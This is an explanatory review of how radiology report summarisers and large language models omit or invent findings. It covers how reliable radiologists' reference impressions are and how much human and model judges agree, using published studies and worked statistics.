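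The number of false alarms is also hard to estimate, because RadNLI's accuracy was measured on sentence pairs that Miura and colleagues had chosen for their similarity. Most sentences in a findings section are unrelated to a given addition, and that test shows little about how RadNLI handles unrelated pairs.

A general language model might do better, but the evidence is mixed. On the RadNLI test, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached an F1 of 89.3, averaged over the three possible answers, when it reasoned before answering. The previous best was 79.8. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025), the later GPT-4o had to answer with a single word and scored 78.0, barely above the RadNLI model's 75.8. To get a reliable rate, experts would have to read each addition alongside the findings, which the students did not do.

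### How does a system come to make these errors?

Many omissions probably stem from repetitive normal reports. In the MIMIC-CXR training data, one normal findings section occurs 1,141 times, nearly always with the impression "No acute intrathoracic process". Trienes and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that a system may learn from such repetition to write the most common impression even when the findings are slightly different. A single extra sentence about a small pneumothorax, for example, might not change the output.

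These systems search for the most probable impression, which can strengthen the effect. Suppose that, for a certain kind of report, radiologists write "no significant interval change" 40% of the time and otherwise choose among dozens of specific conclusions. The stock phrase is then the most probable single impression, so the system may write it every time. This would explain why the baseline system of Zhang and colleagues used the phrase twice as often as radiologists did.

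In one Stanford example, the findings described increasing pulmonary edema and small effusions on both sides. The baseline generated only "no significant interval change", which omitted the effusions and contradicted the reported worsening of the edema. Its outputs were also generally more predictable than human ones. A separate language model, trained on about 222,000 impressions written by radiologists, gave the baseline's outputs a perplexity of 4.8 and the radiologists' text 6.7 (lower means more predictable wording).

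Newer systems that read images show a similar bias towards common findings. In *HalluCXR* (2026), models most often invented lung opacity and pleural effusion, and they missed 75% of fractures and 71% of pneumothoraxes. Some of these errors come from misreading the image, so the figures do not apply directly to summarising.

Reversals can arise from copying. The 2018 design can either write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the findings. At each step, the probability of writing the word *w* is:

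P(*w*) = *p* × P_vocab(*w*) + (1 − *p*) × (sum of *a*ᵢ over all positions *i* where *x*ᵢ = *w*)

Here *p* is the probability of using the vocabulary, and *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that the system gives to the word at position *i* in the findings. If *p* is 0.2 and "edema" receives 60% of the attention, copying alone gives "edema" a probability of 0.48. The formula does not link "edema" to the "no" in front of it, so the system has to learn that link from examples, which it sometimes fails to do.

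A report from Rhode Island shows such a failure. The radiologist wrote in the findings that airspace disease in the right middle lobe, visible on earlier X-rays, was "no longer evident". The baseline copied the mention of the disease but left out "no longer evident", and wrote that it "could represent atelectasis, aspiration or pneumonia". The radiologist had found nothing acute. Copying can also confuse left and right. MacAvaney and colleagues reported that their system, which used the same copying method, sometimes did this, often when the findings mentioned both sides of a body part.

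The list of possible diagnoses in that output suggests that systems also make errors because they learn radiologists' habits without the knowledge behind them. Radiologists often list the likely explanations after an abnormality. The findings in a second Rhode Island report mentioned airspace disease behind the heart and a small effusion but gave no diagnosis. The baseline added the same three explanations (atelectasis, aspiration or pneumonia) and left out the effusion.

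The best evidence that models learn some errors from their training reports comes from systems that write reports from images. Radiologists' reports often compare an image with an earlier one. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022), Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar traced invented comparisons to training on such reports. An experiment in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) supports this. A model that had never received an earlier exam referred to one in 43.0% of its reports. When the researchers removed such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the invented references fell by 99.8%, while its CheXpert F1 fell by 4.0%.

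The findings often mention the earlier exam, so summarising systems should invent fewer comparisons. This may be why the students found added comparisons in only 6% to 9% of outputs. But phone calls and follow-up advice are often missing from the findings, so a system can only leave them out or guess. Other omissions may have no cause in the system, since radiologists sometimes write different impressions for identical findings.

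## How reliable are the radiologists' impressions that serve as references?

Most of the omission and addition rates in the previous section depend on taking the radiologist's impression as the right answer. But radiologists also leave out findings, and they sometimes write different impressions for identical findings. Some of what they write in the impression could not have come from the findings section.

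### Findings that radiologists leave out

At one academic hospital, a program searched all the chest CT reports finalised between October 2009 and September 2010 for pulmonary nodules, small spots in the lung that are mostly harmless but can be early cancers. It found nodules in the findings section of 3,401 reports but in the impression of only 2,162, or 36.4% fewer.

Radiologists probably left some of these nodules out on purpose, perhaps because they were tiny or had not changed for years. According to *The rules of actionable reporting*, a conclusion should explain what the findings mean instead of repeating them, and details that nobody needs to act on can stay in the body of the report. But a nodule that does matter may then get no follow-up. In an Australian study that Ward describes in *How can you improve communication of incidental findings?*, the patient's GP was notably less likely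 to hear about findings unrelated to the reason for the scan if they appeared only in the body of the report.

The nodule counts also show how such omissions distort a score. Suppose a system mentioned a nodule in all 3,401 impressions. Compared with the radiologists' versions, it would have 2,162 true positives and 1,239 false positives, for an F1 of 0.78. A system that left out the same 1,239 as the radiologists would score a perfect 1. (This assumes that every nodule in an impression was also in the findings.)

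A newer and much larger study found a lower figure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two senior radiologists read 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. They looked for errors detectable from the text alone and found at least one in 4.6% of reports. That total includes left-right mix-ups, wrong words and formatting mistakes as well as omissions and contradictions, so the share of reports with an omission must be lower.

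The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of reports with a nodule and the second is a share of all reports. A senior radiologist had also reviewed each Kunming report before it entered the study. The Kunming reviewers defined an omission as a finding that appears in the findings section but not in the impression, or the reverse. Taken literally, this would cover almost every report that describes a normal heart, so the reviewers must have used some judgement and presumably counted only the omissions they thought mattered, whereas the nodule search counted them all.

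Proofreading does not reliably catch these errors. Wang and colleagues gave three other radiologists 300 reports, each with at least one error. The radiologists found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors, and between 51% and 62% of the omissions and contradictions.

### Identical findings, different impressions

Trienes and colleagues looked for exact duplicates among the 122,500 MIMIC-CXR reports they used for training. In 14,596 of them (11.9%), the findings section was identical to that of at least one other report. The table shows four of the repeated texts.

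| Findings section, shortened | Reports | Different impressions | Two of the impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size normal. Lungs clear. No effusion or pneumothorax. | 1,033 | 34 | "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" / "Improving bibasilar atelectasis and decreasing bilateral effusions" |
| Lungs clear. No effusion or pneumothorax. Heart unremarkable. | 753 | 47 | "No pneumonia" / "No acute cardiopulmonary process. No significant interval change" |
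| Heart normal in size. No effusion or pneumothorax. Lungs appear clear. | 25 | 2 | "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary disease" / "No evidence of acute disease" |
| Lungs well expanded and clear. Heart and pleural surfaces normal. | 23 | 15 | "No pneumonia" / "Normal. No evidence of mass" |

Much of this variation is harmless. The two impressions in the third row mean practically the same thing, and a score that compares facts would treat them as equal. In the fourth row, the radiologists were probably answering different questions, since a doctor who suspects pneumonia wants different information from one who suspects a cancerous mass. Another impression for the first text advises special rib images "if there is continued concern for a rib fracture", which only makes sense if someone had asked about a fracture.

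The second impression in the first row has a more serious problem. It describes shrinking effusions, but the findings section records none. The radiologist may have pasted in a standard normal text and then dictated the real conclusion, but we can't tell from the report alone which section is wrong. A system that faithfully summarised these findings would lose points for leaving out the effusions.

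A system that always gives the same output for the same input cannot match all of these references. In the fourth row, the 23 reports have 15 different impressions among them. The most common impression can occur at most nine times, because each of the other 14 occurs at least once. Even the best such system would therefore fail to reproduce the reference exactly for at least 14 of the 23 reports.

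This does not mean that 11.9% of references are unreliable. The 14,596 reports share only 1,036 distinct impressions, and nearly all radiologists wrote the same sentence for the most common texts. The printed examples are also all normal chests, and two radiologists rarely describe a complicated abnormal chest in exactly the same words. A search for exact duplicates is therefore weak evidence of how much their impressions would differ for the patients where an omission matters most.

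### Content that the source cannot support

One MIMIC-CXR reference ends with a note that a doctor had relayed the findings to a colleague by telephone at about 11:00. No system could infer the call from the findings section, because it took place after the radiologist had read the images. Yet the medical students who compared outputs with references had to mark the missing note as an omission, as they did missing follow-up advice. Unlike the phone calls, some of this advice, such as a repeat scan for a nodule, might have been predictable.

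Training on such references does more than produce unfair scores, because it teaches systems to invent. Suppose that, for some kind of findings section, a share *q* of the reference impressions mention an earlier exam, and nothing in the source distinguishes those reports from the rest. Training adjusts the probability *p* that the system gives to such a mention, in order to make the average loss as small as possible:

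L(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 40% of the references mention an earlier exam, the system learns to give that mention a 40% probability for every patient, including those who have never had an X-ray before. If it samples words according to their probabilities, 40% of its outputs will refer to an earlier exam, whether or not the patient had one. If it always picks the likelier option, it will never mention an earlier exam when *q* is 40% and always mention one when *q* is 60%. More training on the same reports cannot fix this, because *p* = *q* is already the optimum.

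Radiologists often make such comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. The true share is somewhat lower, because the most frequent keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases like "emphysematous change", which describe a condition rather than a change over time.

They then tested the effect of removing references to earlier exams. For each X-ray, their system retrieved the best-matching report or sentences from a stock of existing reports instead of writing new text, so any comparison in its output came from another patient's report. They trained a program on 103 hand-edited reports to delete words that refer to earlier exams, ran it on the whole collection and retrained the system. RadGraph F1 for whole retrieved reports rose from 0.0895 to 0.0925. The gain is small, and the original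 system was at a disadvantage because a radiologist and two medical students had also removed the comparisons from the reference reports used for testing. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* gives better evidence that invented comparisons come from the training text, because the same kind of deletion removed nearly all of them in its experiment.

Deleting comparisons with earlier scans also causes problems. A sentence such as "heart size is stable" does not state whether the heart is normal or enlarged, so an editor has to find out and rewrite it. In one example, the deletion program shortened "large bilateral pleural effusions but decreased since previous" to "large bilateral pleural effusions", which is accurate but omits the improvement. This would often be a loss for a summarising system, because the findings section usually describes the change.

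The alternative is to give the system the information that the radiologist had. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained one version of a model on X-rays alone and another on X-rays together with the reason for the exam, the technique and any earlier exams. They tested both on images alone and searched the outputs for 33 words that suggest a comparison. The version trained on X-rays alone used such words in 43.8% of its impressions, and the version trained with context used them in 25.8%. The version trained with context had presumably learned to make comparisons mainly when it had something to compare. Some of the 25.8% may not be comparisons, since "increased" and "developed" can also describe a single image.

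In the findings sections that the same models wrote, the rates were 22.9% and 10.7%, about half as high. A system may be most likely to make a comparison in the impression, which is a reason to be cautious about impressions even when the findings look sound.

### What the radiologist knew

The Boston radiologists who wrote the MIMIC-CXR reports had information beyond their own findings. According to Johnson and colleagues, the radiologists could read a short summary of the patient's condition and the reason for the exam, and could view earlier images beside the new one. Only part of this information reached the report's background section, which many studies discard.

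Adding the background back has helped in some studies but not in others. The 2018 system of Zhang and colleagues needed a separate component to benefit from it, and the Optum team got its best results without it in the 2021 competition. Trienes and colleagues retrained all their systems with the background placed before the findings. Almost every score improved on both collections for systems that write their own sentences. Scores for systems that copy sentences from the report stayed level or fell, probably because a sentence from the background is rarely a good conclusion.

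Kang and colleagues measured how each piece of context affected impressions that a model wrote from images. The impressions scored 53.4 out of 100 for clinical accuracy when the model received all the available views of the chest. The score rose to 55.0 with the reason for the exam, 55.9 with the technique and 57.1 with earlier exams. On a smaller set of test reports that radiologists had reviewed, the total gain was only two points. Context improved the score on the main test set only when it was present in both training and testing.

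These gains may not carry over to summarising, since a findings section already contains some of what the context supplies. They do support the view that part of the mismatch between generated and reference impressions comes from missing information rather than a poor choice of findings. However, background text cannot replace the images. If a radiologist notices something while dictating the impression and never adds it to the findings, a summarising system cannot include it.

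### How far do experts agree?

Other radiologists should be able to spot any faults in the references. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024), five chest radiologists reviewed 60 chest CT reports without seeing the scans. Forty reports had a generated impression and 20 had the original, written by a specialist colleague. The readers gave the originals an average of 3.75 out of 4 for clinical accuracy, against 3.56 for the generated ones, and changed about six words in each original. One reader gave at least one original the lowest possible rating for accuracy.

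The five agreed moderately, with scores of 0.67 for accuracy and 0.57 for style, where 1 is perfect agreement. The generated impression rated least accurate involved a real diagnostic dispute over which of two patterns of lung scarring the findings described. The choice can affect treatment, but Serapio and colleagues noted that assigning a pattern is partly subjective.

A larger study, *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), found much less agreement. It compared three impressions for each of 200 CT reports from a cancer centre in Florida: the radiologist's original, one from a custom model that the company Rad AI had trained on two to five years of reports by the same radiologists, and one that GPT-4.1 wrote from detailed instructions. The raters did not know which impression was which, but some of the paper's authors work for Rad AI, so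 the favourable results for the custom model need independent confirmation.

The ten clinicians who took part were the four radiologists who had written the originals, three independent radiologists and three oncologists. The table shows the independent radiologists' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 3. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha for the 40 reports that more than one of them rated. The preference shares are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

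| Independent radiologists' judgement | Original | Custom model | GPT-4.1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (3 is best) | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.03 |
| Completeness (3 is best) | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Conciseness (3 is best) | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of harm (1 is best) | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Preferred impression | about 43% | about 44% | about 14% | 0.03 |

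An alpha of 0.03 for correctness means that agreement was hardly better than chance. This sounds as if radiologists cannot tell a correct impression from an incorrect one, but the formula allows a milder explanation:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled at random. Suppose two radiologists rate 100 impressions. Both give a 3 to 81 of them, both give a 2 to one, and they differ on the other 18. They agree on 82%, but because nearly all their ratings are 3s, shuffled ratings would agree just as often, and alpha is about 0. If they had agreed that 41 impressions were good and 41 were poor, and differed on the other 18, alpha would be 0.64.

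The correctness ratings are close to the first case, with averages between 2.80 and 2.88. Serapio and colleagues had the same problem with grammar, and did not report agreement because the ratings varied so little. The conciseness ratings are closer to the second case, because GPT-4.1's impressions were about twice as long as the originals and the radiologists consistently marked them down for it.

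However, high ratings do not fully explain the low agreement in the table, because agreement was just as low on the radiologists' preferences, which were split among the three impressions. Perhaps the original and the custom model's version were often so similar in quality that the choice between them was nearly arbitrary. Even if most impressions are fine, a safety study needs to identify the few that are not, and judging by these ratings, the independent radiologists did not single out the same ones.

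The radiologists who wrote the original impressions rated their own slightly more complete than the custom model's (2.87 against 2.74) and preferred them somewhat more often, though the difference in preference could be due to chance. The independent radiologists had no such preference. The oncologists, who use these reports to treat patients, found GPT-4.1's long impressions the clearest but no more useful than the others. Phadke and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct impression to compare against.

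That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the raters were deliberately given no training or shared examples. The two senior radiologists in Kunming independently checked reports for five defined types of error and agreed well on whether a report contained one. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 at the first hospital and 0.85 at a second. Some of those errors, such as typing mistakes, were obvious, but radiologists still seem able to agree on whether an impression conflicts with the findings, even if they disagree about its overall quality.

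### Is there a better standard?

Trienes and colleagues defend the reference as the most reliable benchmark for completeness and relevance when the full clinical context is missing. This is a good argument for relevance, because the radiologist saw the images and knew why the doctor had ordered them, while the findings section alone cannot show whether a small nodule is new or ten years old. But it does not show that the reference is true, because a claim in the reference can contradict the findings, as with the shrinking effusions.

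Collecting several impressions for each report would make the references more reliable. If three radiologists each wrote one, a score could treat findings that all three included as essential and findings that only one included as optional, and weight omissions accordingly. Differences in phrasing would also affect the score less. The extra radiologists could work from the findings and background alone, so that their impressions mentioned no phone calls or unexplained comparisons. Because they would not have seen the images, their impressions should supplement the original, not replace it. The main obstacle is the cost of the extra impressions, since neither public collection has more than one per report.

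Checking each statement against the findings section is the better test for invented content, and it can also be used to remove contradictory references before anyone trains or tests a system on them. How well a language model could do this is disputed. The model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the Kunming reports that contained an error, and about nine in ten of its flags were right, but only three quarters of the contradictions it reported were real. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about two other models, given no examples, in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*.

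Grading errors by severity would stop a missing phone call from counting as much as a missing pneumothorax, but experts agree least about severity. The independent radiologists in Florida had an alpha of 0.05 for the likelihood of harm, although few of the impressions seemed harmful to any of them. The two radiologists who read altered CT reports for Corbière and colleagues agreed much less on which errors were significant than on how many there were. Radiologists could avoid some of this disagreement by listing in advance the findings that must always appear in the impression, such as a new pneumothorax or a misplaced breathing tube. A reader could then use the findings section to count omissions of those items, whatever the original radiologist wrote in the impression.

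## How often do current language models omit or invent findings?

In one set of 105 summaries by GPT-5-mini, 63% contained a statement that the source did not support, such as advice about follow-up, while about 2% contained an invented disease. A published rate of invented content therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers counted. Rates also go out of date quickly. The most detailed comparison of a model with radiologists used GPT-4, and even a study from 2026 tested models accessed in 2025.

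### Adapting a general model

The systems in the earlier competitions mostly learned the task from tens of thousands of reports. Large language models can already summarise, so developers can adapt them with much less training. In *RadAdapt*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of adapting versions of T5 with 223 million or 738 million parameters. Two used only a short prompt, and a third added up to four example reports to the prompt. The other two, prefix tuning and LoRA, trained a small number of new parameters and left the original ones unchanged.

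LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to each large matrix of weights it adapts:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In the larger T5 model, LoRA trained 0.32% of the parameters.

Training worked much better than prompting for these small models. On CT and MRI reports from MIMIC-III, Clinical-T5, the best version of the smaller model, had a RadGraph F1 of 38.2 when trained with LoRA but only 13.0 when given four examples in the prompt. Clinical-T5 had an unfair advantage over plain T5 if its earlier training included the test reports, so Van Veen and colleagues also compared the two on private ultrasound reports from Stanford. Clinical-T5 again did better, by 3.5 points.

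Three radiologists each rated 20 head CT impressions from the larger model and were mostly positive. But one impression contained the phrase "consistent with prior studies" about an abnormality, although there were no earlier scans for comparison according to the reference. A doctor could conclude that the abnormality was old and stable, when nobody knew how long it had been there.

In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), the same team then tested eight models, including GPT-4, on radiology reports and three other kinds of clinical text. They used a memory-saving form of LoRA for the open models and put examples in the prompts of all eight. For each test report, they used the training reports with the most similar findings as examples, showing the model both the findings and the impressions.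 GPT-4, with as many examples as its prompt could hold, did best overall.

The table compares its scores with those of the larger T5 model. MEDCON measures how many medical concepts two texts share.

| Collection | ROUGE-L, T5 with LoRA | ROUGE-L, GPT-4 with examples | MEDCON, GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana collection | not tested | 68.2 | 64.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 44.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
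| MIMIC-III (CT and MRI) | 38.7 | 34.5 | 36.5 |

The GPT-4 scores come from samples of 250 reports per collection, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. On CT and MRI reports, GPT-4's summaries shared fewer words with the radiologists' summaries than a much smaller model's did, but this could reflect different wording rather than more errors.

Adding examples to a prompt can also raise word overlap without making the summaries more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Zeng and colleagues, described in *RadTimeline* (Zhou, Yetisgen and Ostendorf, 2026), adding examples to Llama 3 70B's prompt raised ROUGE-L, but human readers found more factual errors. *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on scores of this kind. It reports gains in ROUGE and RadGraph F1 from an extra stage of training on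 radiology text, but neither score measures how often a model omits or invents a finding.

### GPT-4 against the experts

Van Veen and colleagues had ten doctors compare GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts. Five radiologists judged summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital doctors judged summaries of patients' questions and progress notes (daily records of a patient's condition). For each task, each doctor saw the same 100 pairs in random order, without knowing which summary came from GPT-4. They chose which summary was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information.

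GPT-4's summaries were equal to the experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. These figures combine all three tasks. The table shows each task separately, on a scale from −10 (the expert's summary was much better) to 10 (GPT-4's was much better).

| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Patient questions | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
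| Progress notes | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 had its largest advantage in completeness and correctness on the radiology reports, but was no more concise than the radiologists. Its average advantage in correctness was modest, at 1.7. If the five possible answers were evenly spaced, that average could mean that the readers slightly preferred GPT-4 in 34% of comparisons and saw no difference in the rest. The five radiologists' individual averages for correctness ranged from 0.6 to 2.9.

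In a preprint of the same study, *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that no radiologist had ever found the expert's impression more correct than GPT-4's. The scores in the later version contradict this, because one radiologist must have given some scores below zero, which favour the expert. That radiologist's scores had an average of 0.6 and a reported standard deviation of 3.2. If all the scores had been between 0 and 10, with an average of μ, their standard deviation could not have exceeded √(μ(10 − μ)), which is 2.4 for an average of 0.6.

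The results may also have little bearing on chest X-rays. The experts' impressions in the radiology comparison averaged 44 tokens, compared with 14 in the Indiana collection, 22 in MIMIC-CXR and 61 in MIMIC-III, so most of the reports were probably of CT or MRI scans. The radiologists were also told to ignore recommendations for further scans and references to earlier ones. This was fair to GPT-4, which did not have the earlier scans, but it excluded two kinds of content that summarising systems often omit or invent.

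Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, question whether the study supports its claim that models can outperform experts. They reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024, of which 17 summarised radiology reports. All 30 used existing records rather than tracking how summaries were used in patient care, and only one analysed risks to patient safety.

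### Invented content and possible harm

Van Veen and colleagues also counted three types of false or unsupported content in the summaries:

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changed a fact in the source | 2% | 4% |
| Added information that the source did not support | 5% | 12% |

Between 6% and 13% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one type of error, compared with 12% to 25% of the experts'. These figures are ranges because a summary can have more than one type of error. They also combine the three tasks, so they do not show how often GPT-4 invents findings in radiology reports.

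The comparison also puts the radiologists at a disadvantage, because they had seen the images and could truthfully add details that the findings section does not support. GPT-4 had only the findings section, so anything it added was a guess. But some of the experts' errors were real. In one radiology example, the expert's impression confused left and right, and GPT-4's did not.

Van Veen and colleagues selected 27 pairs of radiology summaries and 44 pairs of progress-note summaries in which readers had seen a difference in completeness or correctness. They asked what harm might follow if a doctor used the worse summary instead of the better one. The experts' summaries scored 22% for the extent of possible harm and 14% for its likelihood, while GPT-4's scored 16% and 12%.

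These percentages cover all the samples, with pairs assumed harmless if they showed no clear difference. If GPT-4 and the radiologist both left out the same pneumothorax, the pair would count as harmless. The results suggest that GPT-4's summaries were about as safe as the experts', or slightly safer, but they do not show how often either kind of summary could harm a patient.

### Changing the source on purpose

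Paschali and colleagues tested newer models on a related task, rewriting impressions for patients. They altered the source impressions to see whether the summaries changed to match. One impression described mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with "no evidence" of inflammation. They changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". A good summary would then describe severe thickening and possible inflammation.

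Researchers used 100 reports from each of three collections: abdominal CT scans, chest CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, and MRI scans from MIMIC-IV. In one test, they replaced up to 1, 4 or 16 terms in each report with alternatives from a list that a radiologist had checked. In the other, they removed the one point, or up to three points, with the most medical terms. Six models summarised every version with both a short and a detailed prompt, and GPT-5 judged the resulting 18,000 pairs of summaries.

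The table shows the results of the term changes for five of the six models. The ranges cover the two prompts.

| Model | Kept the unaltered facts | Added unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85–86% | 28–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70–76% | 35–36% |
| MedGemma (27 billion parameters) | 67–71% | 41–42% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | under 50% | 61–66% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | under 50% | 61–71% |

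The first column is the closest measure of omissions, but it also counts distortions, such as a change in a finding's severity. By this measure, GPT-5-mini failed in about one summary in seven. When whole points were removed, it failed less often, in 5% to 6% of summaries, and added unsupported content in 14% to 18%.

A summary can keep every fact and still add unsupported content. With the short prompt and changed terms, 85.9% of GPT-5-mini's summaries kept the unaltered facts and 30.1% had unsupported content. At least 16% did both, since the two figures add up to 116%. Checking only whether the original findings survived would have missed these additions.

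The models lost words that qualify a disease more often than they lost its name. GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 24% of changed anatomical terms, 22% of changes in certainty and 21% of changed descriptors such as "mild", but only 8% of changed disease names. They missed "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases. A suspicious finding can be the reason for a biopsy, so a patient who reads only about a "spot" may not understand why the doctor wants one. When Paschali and colleagues changed "mild" enlargement of lymph nodes to "marked", Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes", which is true of both versions.

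A model can convey four in five details correctly and still get something wrong in most of its summaries. If it misses each changed term with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it will reflect every change in 80% of summaries with one change, 41% of those with four and 3% of those with 16. The average of the three is 41%, close to the 39% to 40% of summaries in which GPT-5-mini fully reflected the changes.

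These rates may not apply to ordinary reports. Some substitutions, such as "atelectasis" for "embolus", produced impressions that no radiologist would write, and a summary of a contradictory text is more likely to contain errors. GPT-5 may also have overlooked changes that the summaries did reflect, which would make the miss rates too high. Patient summaries differ from radiologists' impressions because they have to explain findings, and the detailed prompt made additions more likely by asking what the findings meant for the patient.

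### Who decides what is invented?

Two radiologists in training checked 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, using the same criteria as GPT-5. For invented content, their agreement with each other had a macro F1 of only 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "invented content" and "no invented content".

A score of 0.46 is about what guessing would produce. If two people label summaries at random, and each marks a share *p* of them as having invented content, their expected F1 is about *p* for that label and 1 − *p* for the other, so the average is about 0.5 whatever *p* is. GPT-5's agreement with each radiologist was barely better, at 0.52. Paschali and colleagues note that GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other. This gives little reassurance about the rates of invented content, because the radiologists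 agreed with each other no more than they would by chance.

The radiologists also seem to have found more invented content than GPT-5 did. At least two of the three judges flagged 66 of the 105 summaries (63%). Over the full test, GPT-5 flagged 18% to 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries with the same short prompt. The smaller sample may have been unusual, but the gap is large enough that the table above could seriously understate how often a radiologist would object.

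Most of the objections concerned less serious additions. In the 66 summaries, Paschali and colleagues classified 100 pieces of invented content:

- 45 recommendations for follow-up
- 15 explanations
- 12 changes in how certain a statement sounded
- 11 extra details
- 9 invented descriptions, such as size or severity
- 6 invented locations
- 2 invented diseases

The 105 summaries contained two invented diseases, a rate of about 2%. A follow-up recommendation can still do harm, for instance by worrying a patient or telling them to wait when they should not. But a doctor told that 63% of summaries contained hallucinations would probably expect errors much more serious than advice to discuss the results.

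Changing the judge also changed the ranking. With MedGemma as the judge instead of GPT-5, MedGemma's own summaries ranked first for keeping facts, and Qwen 3, which had scored below 50% with GPT-5 as the judge, joined the top three. A ranking from a single language-model judge is therefore weak evidence about which model is safest, especially if the judge is also being tested.

### Why published rates differ

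Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, give a range of 8% to 15% for hallucinations in medical imaging and attribute the spread partly to different ways of counting. Some studies record only whether a text contains a hallucination, while others grade its severity. The range does not estimate how often a summarising system invents a finding, because it also includes models that read images and because Salehi and colleagues count omitting essential information as a kind of hallucination.

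The next table shows how much the definition matters, even when every rate is a share of whole outputs.

| Study and system | What counts | Who judged | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trienes and colleagues, four older systems | A finding that the reference lacks | Medical students | 44–57% |
| Van Veen and colleagues, GPT-4 | New information that the source does not support | The researchers | 5% |
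| Paschali and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, changed terms | Any content that the source does not support | GPT-5 | 28–30% |
| Paschali and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, smaller sample | Any content that the source does not support | At least two of two radiologists and GPT-5 | 63% |
| Paschali and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, smaller sample | An invented disease | The researchers, among the summaries flagged above | about 2% |

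GPT-5-mini and GPT-4 had different tasks and sources, and Paschali and colleagues had altered the reports, so the table does not show that GPT-5-mini invents more than GPT-4. The drop from 44–57% to 5% also does not measure progress since the older systems, because many of the findings that the students marked as added were true to the source.

The unit matters as well. Some researchers count the share of sentences with an error, and others the share of reports. If a proportion *p* of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, the share of impressions with at least one error is:

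1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of sentences contain an error, and errors occur independently, about 14% of three-sentence impressions contain at least one, as do about 40% of ten-sentence impressions. Two studies of the same three-sentence impressions could therefore report error rates of 5% and 14%, because one counts sentences and the other counts impressions.

Readers cannot convert a per-sentence error rate exactly into a per-impression rate without knowing how the errors cluster. Errors often occur together because a confusing report can cause several at once. If every impression has three sentences and 5% of sentences contain errors, the share of impressions with an error can be anywhere from 5% to 15%. It is 5% if all three sentences are wrong in every affected impression, and 15% if no impression has more than one wrong sentence.

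The prompt can also change a model's results. GPT-3.5 had a ROUGE-L of 35.5 on Indiana reports when Van Veen and colleagues told it that it was a medical expert, and 27.8 when they told it that it was a wizard in Middle Earth. The wizard prompt is unrealistic, but the gap shows that an error rate applies only to a model with a particular prompt and set of examples.

### Longer summaries

A system can lower its omission rate by writing more. Suppose a findings section has 12 statements, and only two of them, a new pneumothorax and a misplaced breathing tube, require action. A system that copied all 12 would omit nothing and invent nothing, but the doctor would still have to search for the two that matter.

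Zhou and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they asked Llama 3.1 8B to list every lung finding in a set of chest reports instead of choosing the important ones. Two medical students checked 155 of the listed findings against the reports and noticed only three findings that the model had missed, though they may have overlooked others because they started from the model's list. About 14% of the listed findings were irrelevant, for example because they concerned another organ or a medical device. These results still suggest that a small model can find most of what a report contains, and that the harder part of writing an impression is deciding what to leave out.

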